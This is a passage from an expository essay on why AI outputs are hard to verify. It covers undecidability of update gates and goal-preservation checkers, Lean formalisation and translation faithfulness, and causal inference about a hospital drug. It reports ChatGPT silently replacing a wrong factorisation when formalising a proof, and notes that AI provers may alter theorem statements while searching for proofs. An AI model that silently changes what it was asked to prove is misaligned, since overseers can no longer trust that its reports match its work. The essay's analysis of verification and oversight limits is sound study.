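1. G checks that the trace is a valid record of what A could do when given P. If not, G halts.
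2. If the trace ends in any answer other than "well-behaved", G halts.
3. If the trace ends in "well-behaved", G runs P on the same input that G received, and outputs something different from P's result.

If A is accurate, G always halts, because the only step that might not halt is running P, and G runs P only after A has judged it to be well-behaved. But A can never judge G itself to be well-behaved. If it did, someone could give G its own text and the trace of that verdict, and G would have to halt with an output different from its own output, which is impossible.

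Calling G "not well-behaved" would also be false, so an accurate A must abstain. Its users, however, can prove that G is well-behaved with a short argument that assumes A is accurate. A can't use their proof. If it reasoned from its own accuracy to the verdict "well-behaved", G would no longer halt on every input, and the assumption that A is accurate would be false.

A similar problem arises with a time limit. For any number of steps T, some program has a short proof that it does not halt within T steps, but A must answer "don't know" about it unless A itself runs for nearly T steps. The program runs A on the program's own text and halts as soon as A answers that the program won't halt within T steps.

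A weaker standard than accuracy doesn't remove the difficulty either. Suppose A always finishes, and whenever it answers "halts" with some probability, the program's true chance of halting is within 25 percentage points of that probability. Suppose the same holds for "does not halt". A will still always abstain on some program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99.

These results depend on the users being right to trust A. If A sometimes errs, the users' proof that G halts has a false premise. Another program could handle G as well as the users if its developers gave it the premise that A is accurate, though it would then face its own version of G. So the results don't show that humans can out-reason machines, which is what the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose concluded from Gödel's work. Panigrahy and Sharan explicitly make a more limited claim.

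### A consistent reading may not be the intended one

*NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (Young, 2025) addresses whether an AI system can verify that it has correctly interpreted its rules, which sounds closer to the hospital's question. The result concerns how much work this verification takes, not whether it is possible.

In Young's model, the rules contain n ambiguous terms with two possible meanings each, and a list of constraints determines which meanings are compatible. The problem is to decide whether any choice of meanings satisfies every constraint. Young's example is an assistant that must be helpful, be honest and protect privacy:

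- "Helpful" means either doing what users request or serving their best interests.
- "Honest" means either not stating falsehoods or actively correcting misconceptions.
- "Privacy" means either not sharing data or not recording conversations.

An assistant that does what users request needs a record of the conversation, so it can't also refrain from recording. An assistant that actively corrects misconceptions must serve users' best interests, since corrections may go against what they asked for.

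Three terms allow only eight combinations, but 30 allow more than a billion. Young proves that the problem is *NP-complete*, meaning that it is in the class NP and at least as hard as every other problem in that class. The proof translates 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into questions about meaning. 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. In the translation, variables become ambiguous terms, truth values become meanings, and conditions become constraints. A system can check any one reading quickly, but unless P equals NP, no method can solve every case of Young's problem in polynomial time.

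The model leaves out what the person who wrote the rules meant. In Young's example, five of the eight combinations satisfy both constraints, so a consistent reading exists, but this doesn't show which one the writer intended. Young acknowledges the gap and leaves for future work the harder problem of determining whether all consistent readings agree on the terms that matter for safety. If they disagree, he suggests, the system should stop or ask a person. Even if they all agree, the reading could still be wrong, because the constraints themselves may be wrong.

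Young also infers that a system that answers quickly can't have completely verified its reading of complex rules, but this does not follow for any particular set of rules. Ten ambiguous terms have only 1,024 combinations, which a computer can check in a fraction of a second, and even a long list of rules may be easy to check if they rarely interact. Young replies that safety depends on the worst case, because attackers will look for it. That is a good reason not to rely on typical cases, but it does not make response time a test of verification. His practical advice is sounder. Developers can write rules that overlap little, or that a system can apply in sequence, settling one meaning before it applies the next rule.

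### Would an outside checker do better?

The theorem about the gate holds wherever the gate runs. Its owners could run it on a separate computer or buy it from a rival company, and it would still fail on some update. Rice's theorem likewise covers every algorithm, whoever runs it.

Li and colleagues similarly prove that no program can decide, for every AI system, whether the system will always keep its assigned goal. For any computer program, they describe an AI system that pursues its goal while simulating the program one step at a time, and that switches permanently to a different goal if the simulated program halts. A program that could decide whether each such system will always keep its goal would therefore solve the halting problem. They also show that combining several verifiers, or placing them outside the system, does not help. If each verifier is a program, and a program coordinates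 them, a single computer can simulate the whole arrangement, so the theorem still applies.

An oracle that could make these decisions could also solve the halting problem, so it could not be a program. Turing's ideal oracle has this power only by definition, and Li and colleagues add that one would need a separate argument to show that a human or any physical device has it.

Moser and colleagues define a gate as a computer program, so their theorems do not cover a gate that consults a human, as they point out. This is no evidence that a human would make fewer mistakes. A human reviewing the program q would face the same dilemma if q could predict the reviewer's decision, because q could then do the opposite of what the decision required.

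Panigrahy and Sharan's result comes closest to supporting an outside checker, since A's users can settle a question that A can't. But any outsider with good reason to trust A can settle it, including an ordinary program, and each new program has a question of its own that it can't settle. A developer can add checkers indefinitely without reaching one that covers every case.

Missing information is a different obstacle, and Li and colleagues treat it in a separate proof that does not use the halting problem. For example, a bibliography entry can look the same whether or not the cited work exists. No computation on the text alone can determine whether the work exists, but a very simple program with access to a library catalogue can. In the halting problem, by contrast, the program's text is not missing any information.

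The case for outside references therefore rests on missing information, not undecidability. A reference helps by supplying information the system lacks, which running the same computation elsewhere would not do. Li and colleagues do not use Gödel's theorems in their proof about missing information, although they begin their case with the theorems, which can give the impression that the need for outside information follows from them.

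### What the theorems still allow

A limit on checking all possible programs may have little effect on the programs that come up in practice. For any finite list of programs, some table gives the right verdict on each, so no undecidability theorem can rule out a checker that is right about every program anyone will ever submit. The difficulty is finding such a checker and knowing that it is right. Majumdar's framework measures a system's ability by the share of tasks it can solve, weighted by how often they arise. Majumdar shows that every system of the kind he considers leaves some logical task unsolved, but such tasks could still make up a negligible share of the weighted total.

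Attackers can make rare cases common by searching for them, so the worst case deserves more attention in computer security than in ordinary office work. But a checker can guard against bad approvals by rejecting whatever it can't settle. For example, a gate might accept an update only if it comes with a formal proof that the update is an improvement. If the proof system is sound, every update the gate accepts will be an improvement. Checking a proof is a finite task, because the checker only has to confirm that each line follows from earlier ones by the rules.

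The drawback is that the gate rejects some real improvements. Moser and colleagues show that any such gate must reject infinitely many if improvement is defined by a program's true score. One reason is that a program can score 0 by running for ever, and no proof system proves every true sentence of the form "this program never halts". The best-known design of this type is Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, which rewrites its own code only after finding a proof that the change raises its expected utility.

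Moser and colleagues supply proofs of this type for their main theorems, written for the proof-checking program Lean. A computer can therefore verify a proof that no computer can judge every update. This is not a contradiction, because Lean only has to check the proofs it receives.

One can also restrict what the system under test may do. Li and colleagues note that simulation can check any fixed number of steps, so in their model it is decidable whether a system keeps its goal for the next million steps, even if it is undecidable whether it keeps that goal forever. Real computers have finite memories, so one could in principle decide whether a program halts on a given machine by running it until it stops or returns to an earlier state. In practice this may take far too long, since a memory of only 1,000 bits has more than 10³⁰⁰ possible states.

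### Claims of a general proof

Some papers present these theorems as proof that nobody can verify advanced AI at all. Gumbau Mezquita argues that no algorithm can certify the safety of a highly expressive AI system infallibly, completely and with a practical amount of computing. Rice's theorem supports this as a claim about one method for all such systems. The theorem does not apply to a single system considered on its own, though his statement that it makes it undecidable whether "a Turing-complete AGI" is safe could suggest otherwise. Elsewhere he accepts that a verifier can in principle certify one fixed, finite system at one moment, though the computation may be too long to carry out. He objects that the certificate may not cover what the system becomes after it changes itself.

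If an undecidability argument would still work with the checker replaced by a different program on a different computer, it can't show that an outside checker is better than an inside one. Gumbau Mezquita's argument is of this kind, and he correctly concludes that an AI supervisor inherits the limits of the system it supervises. He also claims that any adequate supervisor of a general AI system must be a general AI system. That may be true of a supervisor that has to decide every case itself, but a program that only checks proofs can be far simpler than the system that finds them.

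Under this test, the argument about the two hospitals no longer applies to an outside checker that can ask the managers what they mean by "stay".

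## Semantic correctness: whether the output means what was meant

In the hospital example, a misreading is only one of several ways for the recommendation to be wrong. Formal mathematics rules out most of the others because a program can check the reasoning almost perfectly. If the result still isn't what somebody asked for, the likely cause is a misreading.

### What a proof assistant checks

Lean is a *proof assistant*, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program at its core, the kernel, checks that every step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps, which is a finite task. The kernel could contain a bug, but for most purposes Lean is a sound verifier of formal statements.

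Lean can accept a proof that does not establish its claim, because the keyword "sorry" makes it treat an unproved claim as proved, and an author can add axioms that assume the conclusion. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, therefore requires a list of every axiom on which a proof depends. He claims only that a proof accompanying a language model's output shows that the output meets a stated specification. Proving that a diagnosis is correct would require a formal description of the world, which he does not attempt.

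These precautions don't help if the formal statement is not the intended one. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If n stands for any positive whole number, a formal version is

∀n: (n is even and n > 2) ⇒ there are primes p and q with n = p + q.

Suppose someone types n < 2 instead of n > 2. The only positive whole number less than 2 is 1, which is odd, so no number meets the condition. A claim about every member of an empty set is true, so Lean will accept a very short proof of the mistyped statement, even though mathematicians have tried to prove the real conjecture for almost three centuries.

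The same slip can also produce a false statement. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, which is even and less than 2 but is not the sum of two primes. If the mistyped statement allows n = 0, Lean will accept an equally short proof that it is false, and a careless reader might think that Goldbach's conjecture had been disproved.

### Solutions to a different problem

Many documented misreadings concern problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996. Thomas Bloom collects these problems on a website, which listed 1,105 of them in October 2025. Some entries contained errors. For example, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports the correction of a misprint in problem 1041.

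In November 2025, Harmonic's theorem-proving system Aristotle produced a Lean proof for Erdős problem 124, which concerns writing large whole numbers as sums of powers. The proof was correct, but it applied to a version in which 1 counts as a power. Erdős and three co-authors had also posed a harder version that excludes 1, which the proof did not settle.

*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that the website's wording of Problem 728, about when one product of factorials divides another, was vague and that it was unclear what Erdős had intended. Aristotle's proof became the first recognised case of an AI system solving an Erdős problem autonomously, with no earlier solution found. But *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) describes the result more carefully, as an answer to a strengthened formulation that people interpreted as the intended question.

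Google DeepMind's search of 700 problems that Bloom listed as open gives some idea of how common misreadings are. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that the search addressed 13 of them, five through seemingly new solutions and eight by finding earlier solutions in the literature. Reviewers graded 200 candidate solutions and found only 6.5% "meaningfully correct", a figure that *LeanMarathon* (2026) quotes. According to DeepMind's own report, another 50 (25%) were technically correct but relied on a reading that Erdős did not intend, which often made the problem trivial. Among the mathematically valid solutions, those that misread the problem therefore outnumbered the rest by almost four to one.

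People misread these problems too. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports Bloom's reply that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed.

AI systems have also solved some of these problems as intended. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), written by an earlier critic of using Bloom's list as a benchmark, describes the AI solutions to problems 90, 146 and 183 as a turning point for mathematical research.

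### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI stated in its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, that it was providing Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and would add more. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that, according to the repository, about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and warns that some of the results without Lean versions could contain errors.

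Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that three manuscripts were withdrawn the next day because of a sign error in a proof, and fourteen others were revised. Thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that the withdrawn papers came from a group without Lean proofs. That is to be expected, because Lean would not accept a formal proof broken by a sign error. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but that some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

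Readers have to check both the reasoning and the statement for the results without Lean proofs. If a Lean proof exists, readers who only want to know whether the theorem is true can concentrate on the formal statement and its definitions. Readers who want to rely on the written argument have to check that as well.

### A correct theorem with a wrong proof

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a small example of the problem in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave ChatGPT a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, together with a wrong proof. The proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result even though the written proof was still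 wrong.

They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One lemma in the paper states a bound that needs four extra derivatives of a function, but the corresponding Lean theorem needs five, so it is weaker. Hansen still believes that the Lean code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two distinct proofs. The mismatch therefore probably does not affect the main result, but the Lean code does not show that the paper's own argument is correct. *LeanMarathon* overlooks this when it treats a formalisation as the guarantee that an AI-discovered argument is correct.

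It also matters which problem the code solves. The official prize question about Navier–Stokes has four versions, and OpenAI's result concerns the versions in which an outside force acts on the fluid. A solution to one of these counts for the prize but leaves the question unanswered for a fluid with no outside force.

Bastounis and colleagues also state a theorem that resolving ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than the halting problem. The theorem concerns algorithms that must handle all such texts, but an author asked about one ambiguous sentence can often settle it in a few seconds.

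### Testing whether a translation is faithful

A formal statement is *faithful* if it means the same as the ordinary-language statement it translates. Many evaluations report the *compile rate*, the share of formal statements that Lean accepts as well formed, but an unfaithful statement can also compile, as the mistyped Goldbach conjecture would. *MathAtlas* (2026) therefore counts a translation as correct only if it compiles and is faithful. Researchers have several ways to test faithfulness, and each relies on an unchecked assumption.

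One check is to have a model translate the formal statement back into ordinary language and compare the result with the original. A literal translation of the mistyped conjecture would contain "less than 2", which is easy to spot. But a model that recognises Goldbach's conjecture may write the familiar "greater than 2" instead. The check works only if the translation preserves errors and the person or model comparing the statements notices them.

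Alternatively, two people or models can each formalise the sentence, and Lean can check a proof that their versions are equivalent. This works well for catching typing errors, since the two are unlikely to make the same one. It works less well when they share a wrong assumption. If both assume that a hospital stay starts at surgery, their versions may be provably equivalent and both wrong. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) uses an equivalence check for some cases, but still needs judges and reviewers to decide questions of meaning.

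A third method tests the consequences of the formal statement. Goldbach's conjecture implies that 8 is the sum of two primes, while the mistyped version implies nothing about 8. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) develops this method. Somebody has to know what the intended statement implies, and a finite number of tests can miss a difference. For example, a version of the conjecture limited to numbers below a million would pass every test on a number in that range.

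*FaithformBench* (2026) tests the translator instead. It alters correct statements to make them false and checks whether their formal versions are also false. This catches *silent correction*, where the translator turns a false statement into a true one, as happened with the polynomial. It also catches *error induction*, where a true statement becomes false. It would not catch a translator that turned one true statement into a different true one.

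A verdict on a whole statement doesn't identify which phrase is wrong. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, match each phrase with its formal counterpart and label the match under stated assumptions. This makes the assumptions easier to review, though someone still has to decide whether the original author intended them.

An AI system may also change the statement while it looks for a proof. In *Updates*, the blogger gasstationmanager (2026) recommends keeping the theorem statements in a separate folder and using a program to check that the finished proofs prove exactly those statements. A person then has much less to read, but has to read it carefully.

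### Choosing a reading that is safe to enforce

Sometimes a translation can be useful without being exactly faithful. If a security rule is stricter than its author intended, it may block some harmless configurations, but it won't let a violation through. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, use this fact to translate rules for Amazon's cloud services. They call a formula safe to enforce if everything it permits is also permitted by the intended rule. Their method relies on *entailment*, which holds when one statement guarantees another:

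1. A language model writes several candidate formulas for the rule.
2. A solver, a program that decides logical questions, groups equivalent candidates and orders the groups by strictness.
3. A search starts with the strictest candidates and considers moving to more permissive ones. Before each move, a language model judges whether the intended rule allows the extra cases that the move would permit. If not, the search doesn't make the move.
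4. Another search starts with the most permissive candidates and looks for the strictest requirements that the rule definitely imposes.

Cases that meet the requirements from step 4 but not the formula from step 3 are the ones the candidates leave unsettled.

For example, one rule requires all methods in a "stage", a deployed version of a web interface, to have logging enabled. Four of the ten candidates allowed a stage with no methods, because a rule about all methods holds automatically when there are none. The mistyped conjecture held for the same reason, since it covered no numbers. Three other candidates required at least one method. A majority vote would choose the permissive reading, but AWS, Amazon's cloud division, treats a stage with no logging configured as a violation. The search chose the strict reading and identified a stage with no methods as the disputed case.

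Acar and Goldweber tested the method on 64 rules. For 44 of them, all the candidates were equivalent. A human expert judged the other 20 with the help of test configurations deployed on AWS, and the table gives the results.

| Method | Matched the expert's formula | Safe but stricter | Unsafe | Rejected every candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered search | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Model picks the most consistent candidate | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
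| Majority vote | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Model judges each candidate separately | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The last method used the same model as the ordered search. The model did much better when asked about the difference between two formulas than when asked whether a whole formula captured the rule.

The safety guarantee depends on the model never approving a move it should reject. Acar and Goldweber call the model an oracle, and call it sound if it never makes this error. To measure soundness, they took the expert's formulas as the intended meanings and had a solver check the 30 moves the model had approved. Of these, 22 were right, one was wrong, and the solver couldn't decide seven because some of the relevant facts were not in formal language. The model was right in 96% of the decided cases, but if all seven undecided approvals were wrong, the figure would be 73%. The one known error did not affect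 the final choices.

In a larger test with 152 statements, the researchers confirmed three unsafe choices caused by the model's errors. The true number may be higher, because they inspected only the cases the model had flagged. In ten further cases, no candidate was strict enough to be safe, and the researchers counted these as abstentions. The search had assumed, without checking, that the strictest candidates were safe.

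Claude Opus 4.6 both wrote the candidates and judged the moves, so this "oracle" is not an outside source, despite its name. All five of its sampled verdicts agreed on 86% of the moves, but it could have made the same misreading each time. Acar and Goldweber acknowledge both points and add that no proof can establish that a formula means the same as an English sentence.

### Whether text alone can teach meaning

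Some researchers believe that language models misread requests because of how the models are trained. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They define meaning as the relation between words and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends to communicate.

In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two people on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, and starts to answer in place of one of the people. It manages small talk well. But when the other person is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help because it doesn't know what the words refer to. A modern language model would give sensible advice because it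 has been trained on a great deal of text about bears and sticks. The example therefore predicts performance poorly, though Bender and Koller could reply that good answers don't prove understanding.

William Merrill, Yoav Goldberg and colleagues gave the question a mathematical form in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021). They noted that text contains indirect evidence of meaning, such as a line of code asserting that two expressions are equal. Their imaginary learner can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, and always gets a true answer, but never sees the values themselves. From these answers it has to compute a representation of each expression that reveals which expressions are equivalent. They proved two main results:

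- If every expression has the same value in every context, the learner can succeed. For example, it can go through all expressions in a fixed order and represent each one by the first that is equal to it.
- If values can depend on context, as the value of a variable does in a program, there are families of languages for which no such learner succeeds on every member.

The second result holds because the learner must stop after a finite number of questions. Suppose that in one language a function returns "true" for every number, while in another it does so only up to some limit. If the limit is higher than any number the learner tried, the learner has received the same answers in both languages. This argument has the same structure as the one about the two hospitals, with languages in place of worlds.

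English words change their meaning with context, so the first result does not apply to English. The second result doesn't show that English is one of the languages on which the learner fails, nor does it limit how close an approximation can come. It also requires the learner to be exactly right about every expression, which is a demanding standard. A learner that met it would still know only which expressions match, not what they refer to.

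A common reply to Bender and Koller is that current systems learn from more than form. Developers train them on people's ratings, the results of running code, and often images. Users also explain what they want and correct misreadings, which connects the words to their intentions. This reply describes the systems correctly and is compatible with Bender and Koller's argument, which concerns systems trained on form alone. It also implies that the missing information comes from outside the text.

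This dispute hardly matters for the hospital's question, because even a new clerk who speaks perfect English and has worked in hospitals for years would have to ask these managers what they mean by "stay".

### Which questions to ask

An oracle for meaning has to supply the requester's answers about cases where the possible readings give different results. Suppose the assistant doesn't know whether the managers want length of stay counted from admission or from surgery. Asking about a patient who was admitted and operated on the same day won't help, because both readings give the same length of stay. But if a patient was admitted on Monday, had surgery on Thursday and left on Saturday, the stay is five days from admission and two from surgery, so the managers' answer shows which reading they meant.

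Asking about cases also works better than asking for approval of a definition. The managers would probably agree that a stay is "the number of days in hospital for the operation", whichever day they had in mind.

Identifying the right reading among eight takes at least three yes-or-no questions in the worst case, because each answer can at best halve the list. For 1,000 readings, it takes at least ten. Compiling the list may be harder, since Young's result means that even finding one consistent reading can be slow when many terms interact. Acar and Goldweber's method describes the unsettled cases, which can then be the subject of a question. They also describe work by Barnaby and colleagues (2026), who group candidate programs by what they do and write multiple-choice questions that separate the groups.

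The right reading may be missing from the list. For example, the managers might count from the patient's arrival in the emergency department, the day before admission. If the assistant asks them to choose between five days and two, they may pick five as the closest. If it asks "How many days was this patient's stay?", they will answer six, and the assistant will learn that it has missed a reading.

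Even a complete set of answers would establish only what the managers are asking for, not whether it serves the hospital's goals.

### When the requester has not decided

The managers may never have thought about patients who wait for surgery. If so, there is no fact yet about what they meant on this point, and the query is neither right nor wrong about it. Even an ideal oracle couldn't return a verdict. The managers have to decide how the query should treat these patients, and their decision becomes the standard for checking it.

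The assistant can first run the query both ways. If the drug makes no difference under either definition, the managers may not need to choose. If the results differ, the assistant should describe the patients the two definitions count differently and ask for a decision before revealing which definition favours the drug, because the managers might otherwise choose the one whose result they like. People's answers can also depend on which example they see first, so it is worth asking about a second case and recording the reasons.

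Sometimes the requester is no longer available. Nobody can ask Erdős what he meant by problem 728, so other mathematicians had to choose a reading. If someone found a letter in which he asked for something different, Aristotle's proof would still be valid, but the question in the letter might still need an answer.

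## Causal correctness: what would happen if one acted

Suppose the hospital's managers have decided to count stays from admission, and every date in the records is right. They still need to know what would happen if they gave the drug to more patients, and records of past treatment may not be enough to answer that.

### Three kinds of question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels: observing, intervening, and asking what would have happened. For the hospital, let X = 1 mean that a patient got the drug and Y = 1 that the patient's stay was short. One question from each level is:

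- P(Y = 1 | X = 1), the share of short stays among patients who got the drug.
- P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)), the share of short stays there would be if the hospital gave everyone the drug, whatever the doctors would have chosen.
- P(Y₀ = 1 | X = 1, Y = 0), the probability that a patient who got the drug and stayed long would have gone home early without it. Y₀ stands for the stay this patient would have had without the drug.

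*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) derives all three quantities from a *structural causal model*. Such a model has a rule for each variable, which sets the variable's value from other variables and from background factors outside the model, and a probability distribution over those factors. To find P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)), one replaces the rule for X with X = 1 and leaves the other rules unchanged. For a question at the third level, one runs the rules twice with the same background factors, once as things happened and once with X changed.

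Two dice illustrate how observing differs from intervening. If someone sees that the dice add up to 2, both must show 1, so the difference between them is certainly zero. If someone instead writes "2" on the score sheet, the dice stay as they are, and the chance that the difference is zero is still 1/6.

### Two models behind the same records

Suppose that half of the patients got the drug, half had short stays, and X and Y agree in 80% of the records. For 1,000 patients, the counts are:

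| | Short stay | Long stay |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 400 | 100 |
| No drug | 100 | 400 |

At least two models would produce these records. In model A, patients get the drug at random, and the drug affects Y. Y takes the same value as X, except in a random 20% of patients, where it takes the opposite value. In model B, the drug has no effect. Half of the patients have a mild illness, and doctors give the drug to exactly those patients. Mildness determines Y, again with the opposite value in a random 20% of patients.

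Suppose the hospital gives everyone the drug. Under model A, 80% of stays will be short. Under model B, 80% of the mild half and 20% of the severe half will have short stays, or 50% overall. If nobody gets the drug, 20% of stays will be short under model A and 50% under model B. The drug's effect is therefore 60 percentage points under model A and zero under model B.

The records don't include mildness, so an assistant that has only the records is in the same state under both models, like the assistant at the two hospitals. Rereading the records or adding more wouldn't help, because every possible set of records is equally probable under both models.

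The records do rule out some effects. If everyone got the drug, the 400 patients who got it and left early would still leave early, and the 100 who got it and stayed long would still stay long. We don't know how long the other 500 would stay, so the share of short stays would be between 40% and 90%. By the same reasoning, it would be between 10% and 60% if nobody got the drug. The drug could therefore raise the share by as much as 80 percentage points or lower it by as much as 20, so the records alone don't show whether it helps or harms.

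In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of patients who took a certain drug survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. But if everyone took it, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did. The drug helps patients with a natural resistance to the disease and harms the others, and doctors were rightly giving it mainly to the resistant patients. A manager who decided to treat everyone because of the observed survival rates would cause many deaths.

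### What the hierarchy theorem proves

The *causal hierarchy theorem* of Bareinboim and colleagues extends this to causal models in general. A level *collapses* to a lower one, for a given model, if the facts at the lower level determine all the facts at the higher level. According to the theorem, the models with any collapse form a set of measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth probability distribution has zero probability of being one of them. Such models still exist, just as a line on a dartboard does even though an infinitely sharp dart would almost surely miss it.

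The "almost" is needed only for the step from interventions to what would have happened. The step from observations to interventions has no exceptions, because every model, like model A, has a counterpart with the same observations but different effects of interventions. Ibeling and Icard (2021) state this as a separate result in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*.

An exception at the higher step is a model in which a coin decides X and Y always copies X. Experiments on that system reveal everything about what would have happened, but experiments usually can't do this. Suppose a perfect trial of the drug finds 50% short stays with it and 50% without it. The drug may make no difference to anyone, or it may shorten the stay of one patient in four and lengthen the stay of another one in four, leaving the overall percentage unchanged. In the first case, a patient who got the drug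 and stayed long would have stayed long anyway. In the second, half of those patients would have gone home early without it. A patient's lawyer might want to know which case holds, but the trial can't show it.

Ibeling and Icard prove that no general assumption that would fill this gap can be tested on data, even by a researcher who can run every conceivable experiment. This holds even under a generous standard, which requires only that the test confirm a true assumption in the limit of infinite data while keeping its rate of false confirmations below a fixed bound.

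Like the central argument, the theorem concerns missing information rather than computing power. It applies only to data without causal assumptions, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a proof that causal inference is impossible. Most researchers in the field study which assumptions make it possible. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, describe the subject as needing assumptions beyond those of ordinary statistics.

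### What would decide between the models

The most direct method is to assign the drug by coin flip, which replaces the doctors' rule for X with one unrelated to mildness. Under model A, about 80% of the treated patients and 20% of the others will have short stays, while under model B about 50% of both groups will. A small trial may be enough to distinguish the models. If X and Y agree for 32 of 40 patients, that result is more than 2,000 times as probable under model A as under model B.

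If a trial would be too slow or unethical, an assumption from outside the data can take its place. Pearl's short note *3 layer causal hierarchy* mentions both estimating the effects of interventions from randomised trials and calculating them with a causal network, a diagram of assumptions about which variables influence which.

One such assumption is that mildness is the only thing that influenced both the doctors' choices and the length of stay. If the hospital has recorded mildness, the assistant can compare like with like. It could not do this under model B as described, because every mild patient got the drug and no severe patient did, which leaves nobody to compare. But suppose the doctors had made some exceptions, and the records for 800 patients looked like this:

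| | Got the drug | Short stays among them | No drug | Short stays among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 mild cases | 360 | 315 (87.5%) | 40 | 35 (87.5%) |
| 400 severe cases | 40 | 5 (12.5%) | 360 | 45 (12.5%) |
| All 800 | 400 | 320 (80%) | 400 | 80 (20%) |

The bottom row shows the same percentages as before, but within each group the drug makes no difference. To estimate the effect of treating everyone, one weights each group by its share of all patients, a procedure known as *adjustment*:

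P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = Σₘ P(Y = 1 | X = 1, M = m) P(M = m) = 0.875 × 0.5 + 0.125 × 0.5 = 0.5.

Here M is mildness. The calculation for treating nobody also gives 0.5, so the estimated effect is zero. But the assumption behind the calculation may be false. If the doctors also favoured patients with family at home, who can leave hospital earlier, the adjusted figures would still be misleading. The doctors are best placed to say whether they did this.

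Another method uses an *instrument*, something that changes who gets the drug but has no other connection with the length of stay. Suppose the pharmacy runs short of the drug at random. In weeks with full supplies 70% of patients get the drug, and in weeks with a shortage 30% do. If the drug works as in model A, 62% of stays will be short in the weeks with full supplies and 38% in the others. Dividing this 24-point difference by the 40-point difference in treatment gives the drug's effect of 60 points. If the drug does nothing, the share of short stays will be the same in both kinds of week. The method fails if drug shortages tend to coincide with nursing shortages, because a shortage of nurses could also lengthen stays.

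Knowledge of the mechanism can also help decide between the models. If pharmacologists have shown that the body does not absorb the drug, model A is ruled out. Other assumptions restrict the mathematical form of the mechanisms. Ibeling and Icard mention a result showing that observations alone identify the model if all effects are linear, the noise does not follow a bell curve, and no unrecorded factor influences two of the variables. The last condition rules out model B before anyone looks at the data.

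When several candidate models remain, it helps to choose experiments for which they predict different results. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, automate this choice. Their program performs interventions that distinguish the candidates, discards those that the results contradict, and stops when no permitted intervention can distinguish the rest. If the true system is among the candidates, every remaining candidate then correctly predicts the result of every permitted intervention. Khanzadeh and colleagues also prove that no method based on observation alone can give this guarantee, however much data it has.

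The researchers tested the program on image classifiers trained on pictures of three-digit numbers in which ink colour was correlated with the size of the digit. The classifiers made no errors on new pictures of the same kind, but when the researchers edited one digit, their answers differed from labels based on the digits' shapes 26% of the time. The program needed an average of 13.6 edits per picture to certify what a classifier was responding to. The certificate can be worthless, without any warning, if the truth is not among the candidates. In a test where a classifier bypassed a component that every candidate included, 20 extra random interventions refuted 69% of the certificates that covered that component.

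### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

People who judge an effect from their own experience can get even its direction wrong. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source software they knew well. METR randomly assigned each of 246 tasks to allow or forbid AI tools. The programmers expected the tools to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards estimated that the tools had cut it by 20%. The measured effect was a 19% increase in working time.

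The programmers were present for all of the work, but they did each task only once, either with AI or without it. Nobody could observe how long the same task would have taken the other way, so the programmers had to guess. Assigning tasks by coin flip allowed a fair comparison between similar tasks, which their experience could not provide.

The slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools and may no longer hold. In February 2026 METR reported early results from a follow-up study. Returning programmers from the first trial finished tasks an estimated 18% faster with AI, and new recruits 4% faster, though the uncertainty range for each estimate included no effect. METR considered these figures unreliable and thought the true gain was probably larger. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part and others held back tasks they wanted to do with AI. Randomisation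 gives a fair comparison only for the tasks people submit, and the missing tasks were probably those where AI helped most.

### Causal knowledge from text

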